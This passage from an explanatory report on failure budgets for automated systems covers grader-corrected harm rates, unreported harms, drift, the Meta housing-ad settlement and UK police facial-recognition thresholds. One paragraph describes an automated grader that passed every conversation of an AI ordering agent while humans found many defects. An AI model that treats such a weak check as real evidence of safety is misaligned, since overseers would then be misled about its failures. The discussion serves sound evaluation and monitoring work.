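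But when failures are rare, a small error in the specificity can make the correction badly wrong, because nearly everything the grader flags is a false alarm. Suppose the office believes the specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%. The grader then flags 1.11% of letters, and the formula gives 12 demeaning letters per 10,000, which is over the limit. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a negative number. People would have to label about 38,000 acceptable letters to measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, and even an error of that size is enough to produce these wrong answers.

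*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the grader's errors from a human-labelled sample and widening the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels produce an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be good enough for measuring a model's accuracy, but it is far too wide for checking a limit of 0.1%.

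*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader with an estimated specificity of 96.8%, so its correction was valid only for reported rates of at least 3.2%, and it treated lower rates as zero. The correction also assumed that the grader was equally accurate on every case. If the office's grader is worse at judging letters in Polish, for example, a single correction for all letters will give the wrong rate for Polish speakers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

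Graders can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The formula can't recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero.

The cause was partly organisational. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grading model's output mentioned a suspected bug in 125. But the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so these notes had no effect. This is one company's study of its own product, but other operators could easily make the same mistake. The benefits office could guard against it by planting a few demeaning letters and checking that they are counted in its budget figures.

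For rare harms, using the grader only to make a shortlist is safer. Staff could read the 1,009 letters it flagged, identify the 9 that are actually demeaning, and then read a random sample of the unflagged letters to look for a pattern in what the grader misses.

### Harms that nobody reports

Counting only successful appeals would take the office even less effort, but it would undercount wrongful suspensions, especially in the minority. Suppose half of the wrongly suspended claimants in the majority appeal, but only a tenth of those in the minority do, perhaps because the appeal form is available only in English. If every appeal succeeds, the office counts about 25 wrongful suspensions in the majority and 5 in the minority. It appears to have used less than a third of its budget, and the minority's rate appears to be 0.5 per 1,000 when it is 5.

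Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for serious harm before reporting that a trial found none. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they haven't been burgled, that is much stronger evidence of a low burglary rate than if 10% say so and the rest don't answer.

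AI systems may often fail silently too. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented AI failures and found that in 19 no alarm went off, and people discovered the failure only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All 36 cases eventually became public, so they can't show how many failures stay hidden.

The office should therefore review every suspension, whether or not the claimant complains. It should also contact claimants who don't respond to a suspension. If it records their silence as an admission of fraud, its error rate will look lowest among the people who find it hardest to defend themselves.

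### Repeated checks and drift

An operator that tests often enough will eventually get the result it wants by chance. If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 cases has a 5% chance of containing no failures. A developer who draws ten such samples has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could publish only that one. After release, repeated testing can instead make a system look worse than it is. If the office runs a monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The usual solution is to plan the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each, as the hormone trial's monitoring board did.

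The office doesn't need this correction for harms it counts in full. Once it has wrongly suspended 99 people, it has exceeded a budget of 98, even if bad luck was part of the reason. It should also watch how quickly it is using the budget. If it has wrongly suspended 49 people by the end of March, it is on course for 196 by the end of the year and should act before the 99th.

A good test result also goes out of date. The government may change the rules for housing support, a recession may bring in new kinds of claimant, or the supplier may update the model. Any of these can change the system's performance, gradually or suddenly, which is known as drift. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms monitor changes in the data, regularly test the system on cases with known answers, and switch to a fallback when accuracy drops below a set level. It also advises them to define in advance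 "how bad is too bad". *CENTRY* goes further and proposes continually updated estimates of how much of the risk budget the data, hardware and models are each using.

Abbas and colleagues suggest checking an update by running the old and new versions on the same cases and counting how many outcomes differ. If 60 of 10,000 past claims get different outcomes, caseworkers can read all 60. This matters even if the total number of suspensions stays the same, because errors may have shifted from one group of people to another. The comparison wouldn't catch changes in the wording of the office's letters, so those need separate checks.

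### What overspending should trigger

Halting new releases, the usual response in software, isn't enough for the benefits office, because the version already in use would go on suspending the wrong people. The office could adopt rules like these:

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Any wrongful suspension | Restore the payments, compensate the claimant and correct the record |
| Wrongful suspensions on course to exceed a limit | Caseworkers check every flag before suspending anyone, and a named director investigates |
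| Overall or group limit exceeded | Stop automatic suspensions for everyone until a corrected version passes the original tests |
| Any severe harm | Stop automatic suspensions immediately and ask an outside reviewer to investigate |

Some of these responses are warnings and others interrupt the service. Auditors also make this distinction. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement prepared for a US Senate forum, compares monitoring an AI system to flying a plane. The cockpit dials represent the main ways the system can fail, and a "redline" on a dial marks the largest acceptable difference between groups. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a slide presentation that uses the same metaphor, separates warning from intervening and notes that targets can change over time.

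If an update caused the problem, the fastest remedy is a rollback to an earlier version. A rollback won't help if the earlier version had the same fault or if the claimants have changed. In either case, the office has to pause automatic suspensions and let caseworkers decide. If nobody replaced the screen during a three-month pause, the office would keep paying about 325 improper claims that the screen would have caught. The office should accept these payments when it sets the limit, because managers who first learn of them during a crisis will be tempted to raise the limit instead of pausing the suspensions.

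At the earlier figure of £20 a check, human review of all 1,400 flags would cost £28,000 a year, so under ALARP the office should probably be doing it already. But caseworkers may approve whatever the software suggests. Abbas and colleagues cite research that found this tendency in experts as well as novices. The office can test for this by mixing claims it knows are proper into the caseworkers' queue and counting how many they suspend.

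Redress should not depend on how much of the budget is left. The first person the office wrongly suspends in January has lost as much as the 99th, and has the same claim to back payments and to compensation for overdraft fees or rent arrears. The office should also look for other claimants affected by the same fault, because if it suspended one shift worker for irregular hours, it has probably suspended others who never appealed.

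### What companies' own rules ask for

Companies have had written rules for parts of this process for several years. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) requires product teams to document acceptable error rates for every AI system and to identify uses that need lower rates, including of false positives and false negatives. Where service quality might differ between demographic groups, teams must set a target for the largest acceptable difference and document any minimum level of performance for all groups. They must consider groups defined by a single factor and groups defined by a combination, such as older women.

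A separate rule covers systems that affect access to jobs, housing, social welfare and other essentials. It requires teams to set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive resources or opportunities. In the benefits example, this would limit the gap between groups in suspension rates but not the gap in wrongful suspensions. The office would have to address wrongful suspensions through its error rates.

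Microsoft leaves numerical targets to its product teams and has none for stereotyping or demeaning output because, it says, methods for reducing those risks are less advanced. Its standard still requires plans for unexpected failures, including how long it would take to roll back the system or switch off a feature everywhere.

If a system later misses a target, the team must consult its reviewers and carry out a plan to close the gap. The team doesn't have to suspend the system unless evidence shows the system is unfit for its intended use, and even then the team may fix the problem instead. These targets are therefore weaker than the benefits office's budget, under which exceeding a limit automatically stops benefit suspensions. They are still more demanding than a published rate, because the team has to name an acceptable figure before release and explain any remaining gap to customers.

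Interviews from the same period suggest that practice was far from such rules. Between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but in some organisations product teams could choose whether to take part. One programme manager described teams that struggled with the question "What's fair enough?" and worried about being liable if they answered it wrongly.

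Participants also said they had no rigorous way to find these harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. It was often unclear who was responsible for a dataset or component, and the people who assessed a risk didn't always have the power to act on it. Product teams earned credit for launching features, so a reviewer who asked for a delay was working against the team's incentives. Because of these problems, a budget needs a named person with the authority to stop the system. The interviews are more than four years old and cover only a few companies, mostly large ones, so they don't show how common the problems are today.

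## What happened when a court settlement set a numerical limit on bias?

In January 2023, Meta and the US Justice Department agreed on limits to how unevenly Facebook and Meta's other platforms could show housing ads to men and women and to different racial groups. A court adopted the limits as an order, and Meta met them in all five public compliance reports. The ads went to more balanced audiences, but outside researchers found that they also reached fewer people, because the limits covered how views were divided between groups but not how many people saw an ad.

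### The complaint and the settlement

In 2016, ProPublica revealed that Facebook (now Meta) let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. The company later restricted such choices, but researchers kept finding that ads reached lopsided audiences even when the advertiser chose a neutral one. Meta's own software caused this, because it selects who within the chosen audience sees each ad, mainly those it predicts will respond.

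The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, alleging that these predictions relied partly on race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum the Act allowed. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to make the people who saw a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser had chosen.

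The settlement did not specify how close the two had to be. The parties agreed on a limit in a letter to the court (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), and their agreement extended the court's oversight to 27 June 2026.

### How Meta measures "variance"

Meta's "variance" is different from the statistical term. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that it compares two ratios for each group:

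- The eligible ratio is the group's share of the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to how many ads they saw, so someone who saw 900 counts three times as much as someone who saw 300.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the ad's impressions. An impression is one showing of the ad to one person.

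Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from women to men for the split to match the eligible audience. For race, the formula covers four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

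A variance of 10% can hide a large gap for a small group. If African Americans are 12% of the eligible audience but get only 2% of the impressions, and white users get the missing 10 points, the variance is 10%. African Americans would see the ad at a sixth of the expected rate.

### What the limits tolerated

The settlement limited the variance of most, but not all, housing ads. The table shows the share of ads with more than 1,000 impressions that had to stay within each limit, and the share that did. The figures come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

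| Limit on variance | Required by April 2023 | Achieved, January–April 2023 | Required from December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

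Slightly lower requirements applied to the larger set of ads with at least 300 impressions.

These limits amount to a failure budget. An ad failed if its variance was over 10%, and in each four-month period Meta could let 8.3% of ads fail by gender and 19% by race. Exceeding the budget would have breached a court order. But the ads allowed to fail by race could exceed the 10% limit by any amount, so an ad that Meta showed only to white users counted the same as one with a variance of 11%.

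The letter to the court doesn't explain why the parties chose 81.0% or 91.7%. Figures this precise probably came from estimates of what the system could achieve, not from a judgement about how much inequality people looking for a home should have to accept.

The limits also left out most of the characteristics in the complaint, which alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as race and sex. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the limits do not account for combinations of characteristics either. If an eligible audience were half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half, Meta could show an ad only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, and the variance would be zero for both race and gender.

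### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is how likely Meta thinks the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of $4 and a quality score of 0.01, and its strongest rival has a total value of 0.10. If Meta gives a man a 3% chance of clicking, the ad's total value is 4 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.13, and he sees it. If Meta gives a woman a 2% chance, the total is 0.09, and she sees the rival ad instead. Over thousands of auctions, a small difference in predictions can produce a very uneven audience.

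The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win. If it raises the bid for the woman to $5, the ad's total value becomes 0.11 and she sees the ad for the flat. The software that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of her as a user and the ad's latest variance measurement, but not her gender or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. The summary presumably reflects gender and race indirectly, or the adjustments wouldn't work. Advertisers usually set only an overall budget, and Meta doesn't tell them how the system has changed their bids or costs.

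To measure variance, Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It has no record of their race, so it uses census data to estimate the probability of each race from a person's surname and postal area. If one race has a probability above 50%, Meta counts the person in that group. It then adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.

These choices can affect whether an ad passes. When Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from about 3% to 14% because of the noise alone. Across thousands of ads, the effect mostly averaged out. Raising the probability threshold from 50% to 60% changed the share of ads within a limit by at most 2.3 percentage points. That is less than the 4.5-point margin by which Meta met its 10% limit for race in 2024. But these tests don't show how often the method gets real people's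 race wrong.

### What the reviewer could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends it a table of housing ads that breaks down each ad's eligible audience and actual impressions by group. Guidehouse recalculates the variances and checks how many ads are within the limits. Its results have matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly.

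Guidehouse also created 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary ads and ran them through Meta's process. It found no bias in how Meta sampled the eligible audience, and its own race estimates closely matched Meta's. For the 2024 report, it recounted every ad with questionable data as a failure. The share of ads within a limit fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, and Meta still passed. Counting these ads as failures is a good way to deal with uncertainty, because missing data couldn't help Meta.

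However, Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies and has no data on individual users. Imana and colleagues note that this limits Guidehouse's ability to check the totals. It could compare them with test ads of its own, but it doesn't run any. It also gets no information about advertisers' costs, so it could not have noticed if the system made housing ads more expensive.

### The case for the system

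U.S. Department of Justice officials called the settlement groundbreaking in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It was the first time a court had supervised how Meta targets and delivers ads, and the Department had concluded that the system would substantially reduce the differences between eligible and actual audiences. The Department also wanted to warn other technology companies that they would be held accountable for biased algorithms.

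Meta argued more cautiously in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Austin acknowledged that approaches to fairness in digital advertising were still evolving, but argued that Meta couldn't wait for consensus before addressing possible discrimination. He considered this especially important for housing, job and credit ads, because past unequal treatment still affects people's economic opportunities. In October 2023 the company extended the system to US job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require.

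Guidehouse's figures support the claim that delivery became more even. Between early 2023 and mid-2024, the share of larger ads within the 10% limit for race rose from 77.2% to 85.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because from 2024 the reports also included ads that had started before the reporting period. Both figures date from after the system's launch, so they don't show how uneven delivery was without it.

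### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could satisfy the settlement without giving more people access to housing ads, partly because the limits count impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender has half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad.

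The limits also give every ad the same weight, so an ad with a million impressions counts no more than one with just over a thousand. Meta could therefore meet its targets on small ads and let the largest ones fail. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 political ads, a category for which Meta publishes data. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, and the largest 19% of them had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 10% limit for race while most impressions came from ads that exceeded it.

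There is no evidence that Meta did this. The Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads, and in 2024 ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than all ads with at least 300. But these figures don't rule out worse results for the very largest ads, which are few. The researchers recommend separate targets for small and large ads, which would settle the question.

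Their third objection is that the terms, like the four-fifths rule, permit levelling down. Suppose an ad for a flat reaches 600 men and 400 women. Meta could reach equality by showing it to 100 more women and 100 fewer men, but it could also stop showing it to 200 of the men. The women who see the ad might then face less competition for the flat, but no additional women would hear about it. The researchers suggest preventing this by requiring that the total number of impressions not fall.

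### What the experiments found

To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. An advertiser turns the system on by declaring that an ad is for housing. Meta can reject undeclared housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things and declared only one of each pair as housing. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and expected some of these ads to reach uneven audiences without the system.

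Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Its audience was 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Six ads, each tested separately for race and gender with three audiences per test, made 36 pairs.

Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

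The size of the improvement is uncertain because outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios. The researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system, which assumes the system was hitting its target. If those ads had all missed the target in the same direction, they would still have looked accurate. Even so, the system clearly changed who saw the ads.

It also reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are largely the same result, because with a fixed budget, reaching fewer people means paying more for each. Meta's software had favoured showing the hair product ad to Black women. In four of the six pairs for that ad, both groups being compared saw it less often with the system on, so equality came partly from levelling down.

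When the system reduces an ad's total audience by about 10%, it is more likely to help a disadvantaged group if the original audience was very uneven. If an ad originally reaches 600 men and 400 women, and the system equalises the two groups but reduces the total to 902, the ad reaches 451 of each, so 51 more women see it. If the ad originally reaches 550 men and 450 women, the same reduced total means that only one more woman sees it and 99 fewer men do. The tested ads were small, ran in one state and were not for housing, so the average loss for real housing ads could be larger or smaller.

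The researchers also declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad. Meta uses the system for those categories too, but has no legal limits to meet there.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
| --- | --- |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| None of these (system off) | 60–65% |

When the ad ran as a job or credit ad, its variance stayed above 10%. The test covered one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal limits made a difference, because the company used the same kind of system much less strictly where no court required a result.

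### Splitting the budget instead

Fairness was possible without this loss of reach. Imana and colleagues compared the system with a simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group for the same total budget.

The researchers don't present splitting budgets equally as a finished solution, because it doesn't guarantee equal impressions. Advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using its race estimates. Every ad would need eight campaigns, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Still, the experiment shows that Meta's system was not the best available way to make delivery more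 equal. Under a duty like ALARP, Meta would have had to consider such alternatives even while meeting its limits, but the compliance targets required only low variance.

### The end of court oversight

The last report on the Justice Department's case page is Guidehouse's fifth, from October 2024 and updated that December. Five more four-month periods ended before the court's oversight was due to expire on 27 June 2026, but no reports on them appear to be public. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* was last revised in January 2025. Meta had promised to post reports "on an ongoing basis", but Austin's page has no update after December 2023.

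The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact cases, which began in April 2025, may be part of the reason, though neither side has publicly explained the gap. There is no public record of whether the oversight ended on schedule or whether Meta still keeps housing ads within the limits. If it does, it is now doing so voluntarily. Meta also applied the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, which remained almost as uneven as ads without it.

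## What happened when British police had to choose between less bias and more leads?

In autumn 2024, British police chiefs tightened the face-matching software that searches their national photo database, because it wrongly matched women, Black people and younger people more often than others. They reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that they were getting far fewer possible suspects. London's Metropolitan Police uses a strict setting when it scans faces in the street, but eight of the ten people it falsely flagged in one year were Black. The police do not appear to have decided in advance, in either case, how many false matches would be too many.

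### Searches of the Police National Database

Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million photos in the Police National Database. The software gives each photo a similarity score and lists those that score above the decision threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces, and an investigating officer looks for other evidence. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and treat the results as intelligence rather than evidence.

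The person most at risk from a false match is the one whose database photo the software lists by mistake. Police take these photos when they detain people, so the database can include people who were never convicted of anything.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstruct the dispute from National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review commissioned by the Home Office, the interior ministry, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed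 its decision the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500 in the number of searches with a possible match. Not all of the missing 10,500 were useful leads, because the figures include searches that returned only innocent people.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published its review as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It tested the software on photos of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, searching for them among about 180,000 photos, nearly all real custody photos divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the same person, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, the database had no other photo of the person, so any match was false.

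| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is very uncertain because the standard error for white women is as large as the estimate. A single false match would produce a standard error that large, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio. But there is little doubt that a large gap exists. At the same threshold, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

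The ratio is also a poor guide to the harm. At 0.70, nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women who are not in the database return someone else, yet that rate is only about five times the rate for white women.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. Based on the laboratory's results, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

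The test photos were mostly clear, but real searches often use poor stills from security cameras, so correct matches may get lower scores. This could help explain why the police lost so many matches at the stricter setting, even though raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7% of correct matches in the laboratory. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

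A higher threshold can make the disparity look worse while harming fewer people. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed as the best match if the people pictured had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. With no threshold, the software always lists someone, and about 14% of the wrong best matches are Black. With a threshold of 0.70, that share rises to 25%, but only 13% of the searches return anyone. So for every 100 searches, the number of Black people wrongly listed first falls from 14 to about 3. A limit on disparity alone could have led the police to reject a change that prevented most of these wrong matches.

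### Was the reversal justified?

The police's best argument is that people check every match before anyone acts on it. A higher threshold can leave the right suspect off the operator's list, while a wrong face on the list does no harm if the operator rejects it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the NPCC documents.

That is only limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many innocent people the police have questioned because of a false match. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The software also selects faces that look alike, which operators are most likely to confuse.

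Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The laboratory's results are less bleak. Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and still found 97.4% of the right people. More correct matches would probably be lost with poor pictures, but under a duty like ALARP the police would have had to test such a compromise and justify rejecting it. To judge the reversal properly, we would need to know how many correct leads it restored for each person wrongly listed, which the figures of 56% and 14% don't show.

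The reversal was probably easier because the NPCC hadn't set a maximum false match rate for each group beforehand. Forces noticed the missing leads within weeks and complained, while people wrongly listed in a police search usually don't know about it. With a maximum in place, forces would at least have had to argue openly for raising it.

### What the government told people

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to list people from some demographic groups incorrectly. The next day, the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained that it had heard about the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular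 contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity.

In October 2023 the policing minister encouraged forces to double their use of the system, according to a government letter published by the UK Parliament. The letter also mentions that the laboratory was testing the software.

The Home Office replied to the findings that police had reissued training and guidance, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It had also bought new software that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also had no significant gap in false matches at settings of 0.85 or above, so this promise depends on which setting police use. The Home Office planned to test the new software in real searches in early 2026 and expected to start using it that year. By early December, it does not appear to have announced that the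 new software had replaced the old.

### Is there a limit on false alerts in the street?

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a similarity score exceeds a set threshold, the system alerts officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for false alerts comes from national guidance, though it is sometimes taken for a legal limit. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) says the rate "should be 0.1% or less" in most scenarios, and calculates it by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of people who pass through the camera's recognition zone. The senior officer responsible decides how many false alerts are acceptable. The guidance sets no penalty for exceeding the rate, so the rate is a target rather than a failure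 budget. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a court ruling on the Met's own policy (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) lists six conditions for using the cameras, none of which is a maximum false alert rate.

The target is also too loose to matter. The Met scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, so a rate of 0.1% would have allowed over 3,000 false alerts. The system produced only 2,077 alerts in total, according to Jacques (2025) in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, so the target would have been met even if every alert had been false.

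In practice, the decision threshold does much more to limit false alerts. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the Met's software, which differs from the national database's. Volunteers walked past cameras about 4,000 times during real police operations in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the video against 178,000 custody photos of other people to count false matches, and added the volunteers' own photos to see how often the software recognised them.

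| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The Met normally uses a threshold of 0.64, so here the police accepted fewer leads in return for fewer false matches. One likely reason is that a false alert disrupts their work more in the street, where officers have to stop what they are doing and confront a stranger, than in a database search, where an operator can dismiss a face in seconds. The police made this choice themselves. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that no law or formal policy required a particular threshold in 2024, and the Met's Lindsey Chiswick suggested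 that police could lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack.

Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 and found no statistically significant racial imbalance there, but that doesn't prove the system was balanced. With slightly different camera settings, the system falsely matched seven people at 0.60, four Asian and three Black. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white is 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. This comparison was chosen after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than the 1.5% suggests, but it is still a reason for a larger test.

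### Ten false alerts and two denominators

The Met reported 10 false alerts for 2024–25. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers did not stop four of the people misidentified and spoke to the others for under five minutes. The Met gave the false alert rate as 0.0003%, a share of more than three million faces. About 0.5% of the 2,077 alerts were false.

Both figures are correct. The first is a passer-by's risk of a false alert, about 1 in 300,000, and the second is the share of alerts officers receive that are wrong, about 1 in 200. Both are low, but the choice of denominator has caused confusion before. When the Met claimed that an earlier system produced a false alert for 1 in 1,000 faces, DIGIT contrasted this with an independent report that had found the system "81% inaccurate", which was a percentage of matches rather than faces.

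The count of false alerts may also be too low. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 13 false alerts up to early September and more than 35 "true" alerts that are "unconfirmed", presumably because no officer established who the person was. If a third of those were false, the number of false alerts would roughly double.

### Is eight out of ten a coincidence?

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met said that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Whether that is true depends on how many of the people at risk were Black. If each false alert is independent and everyone at risk is equally likely to trigger one, the chance of eight or more out of ten is:

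| Black share of those at risk | Chance that at least 8 of 10 are Black |
| --- | --- |
| 13.5% (London's population in 2021) | About 4 in a million |
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

The Met doesn't name its comparison group in the passages the BBC quotes, but under a conventional two-sided test, eight out of ten would be statistically insignificant only if that group were more than about 44% Black. London's population is well below that share, but the people on the watchlist, or those who triggered alerts, might be above it.

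The people who walk past the cameras are the right comparison for a limit on false alerts, because they are the ones at risk. Their ethnic mix is uncertain. Hyphen (2024) reported in October that the campaign group StopWatch had criticised the lack of an ethnic breakdown of the faces scanned. The Met had told the group that it couldn't provide one even for the people its officers had engaged with. More than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents, according to the Greater London Authority, so the Black share of those scanned was probably above 13.5%. But even if it was 25%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

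A comparison with the watchlist or with all alerts would measure something different. As with COMPAS, alerts could be about equally reliable across ethnic groups even if innocent Black people faced a much higher risk of a false alert.

The imbalance doesn't prove that the software is biased, though the cause makes little difference to the person stopped. In the laboratory's tests of the national database, most false matches were between people of the same sex and ethnic group. So if many people on the Met's watchlist are Black, Black passers-by will have more potential lookalikes on it, even with software that is equally accurate for everyone.

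If 13.5% of the three million faces belonged to Black people, their risk of a false alert was about 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 1.3 million for everyone else. Both rates were far below the national target of 1 in 1,000, but the rate for Black people was about 26 times as high.

### The judicial review

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers checking the match doubted that they had the right man, but they still stopped him, questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

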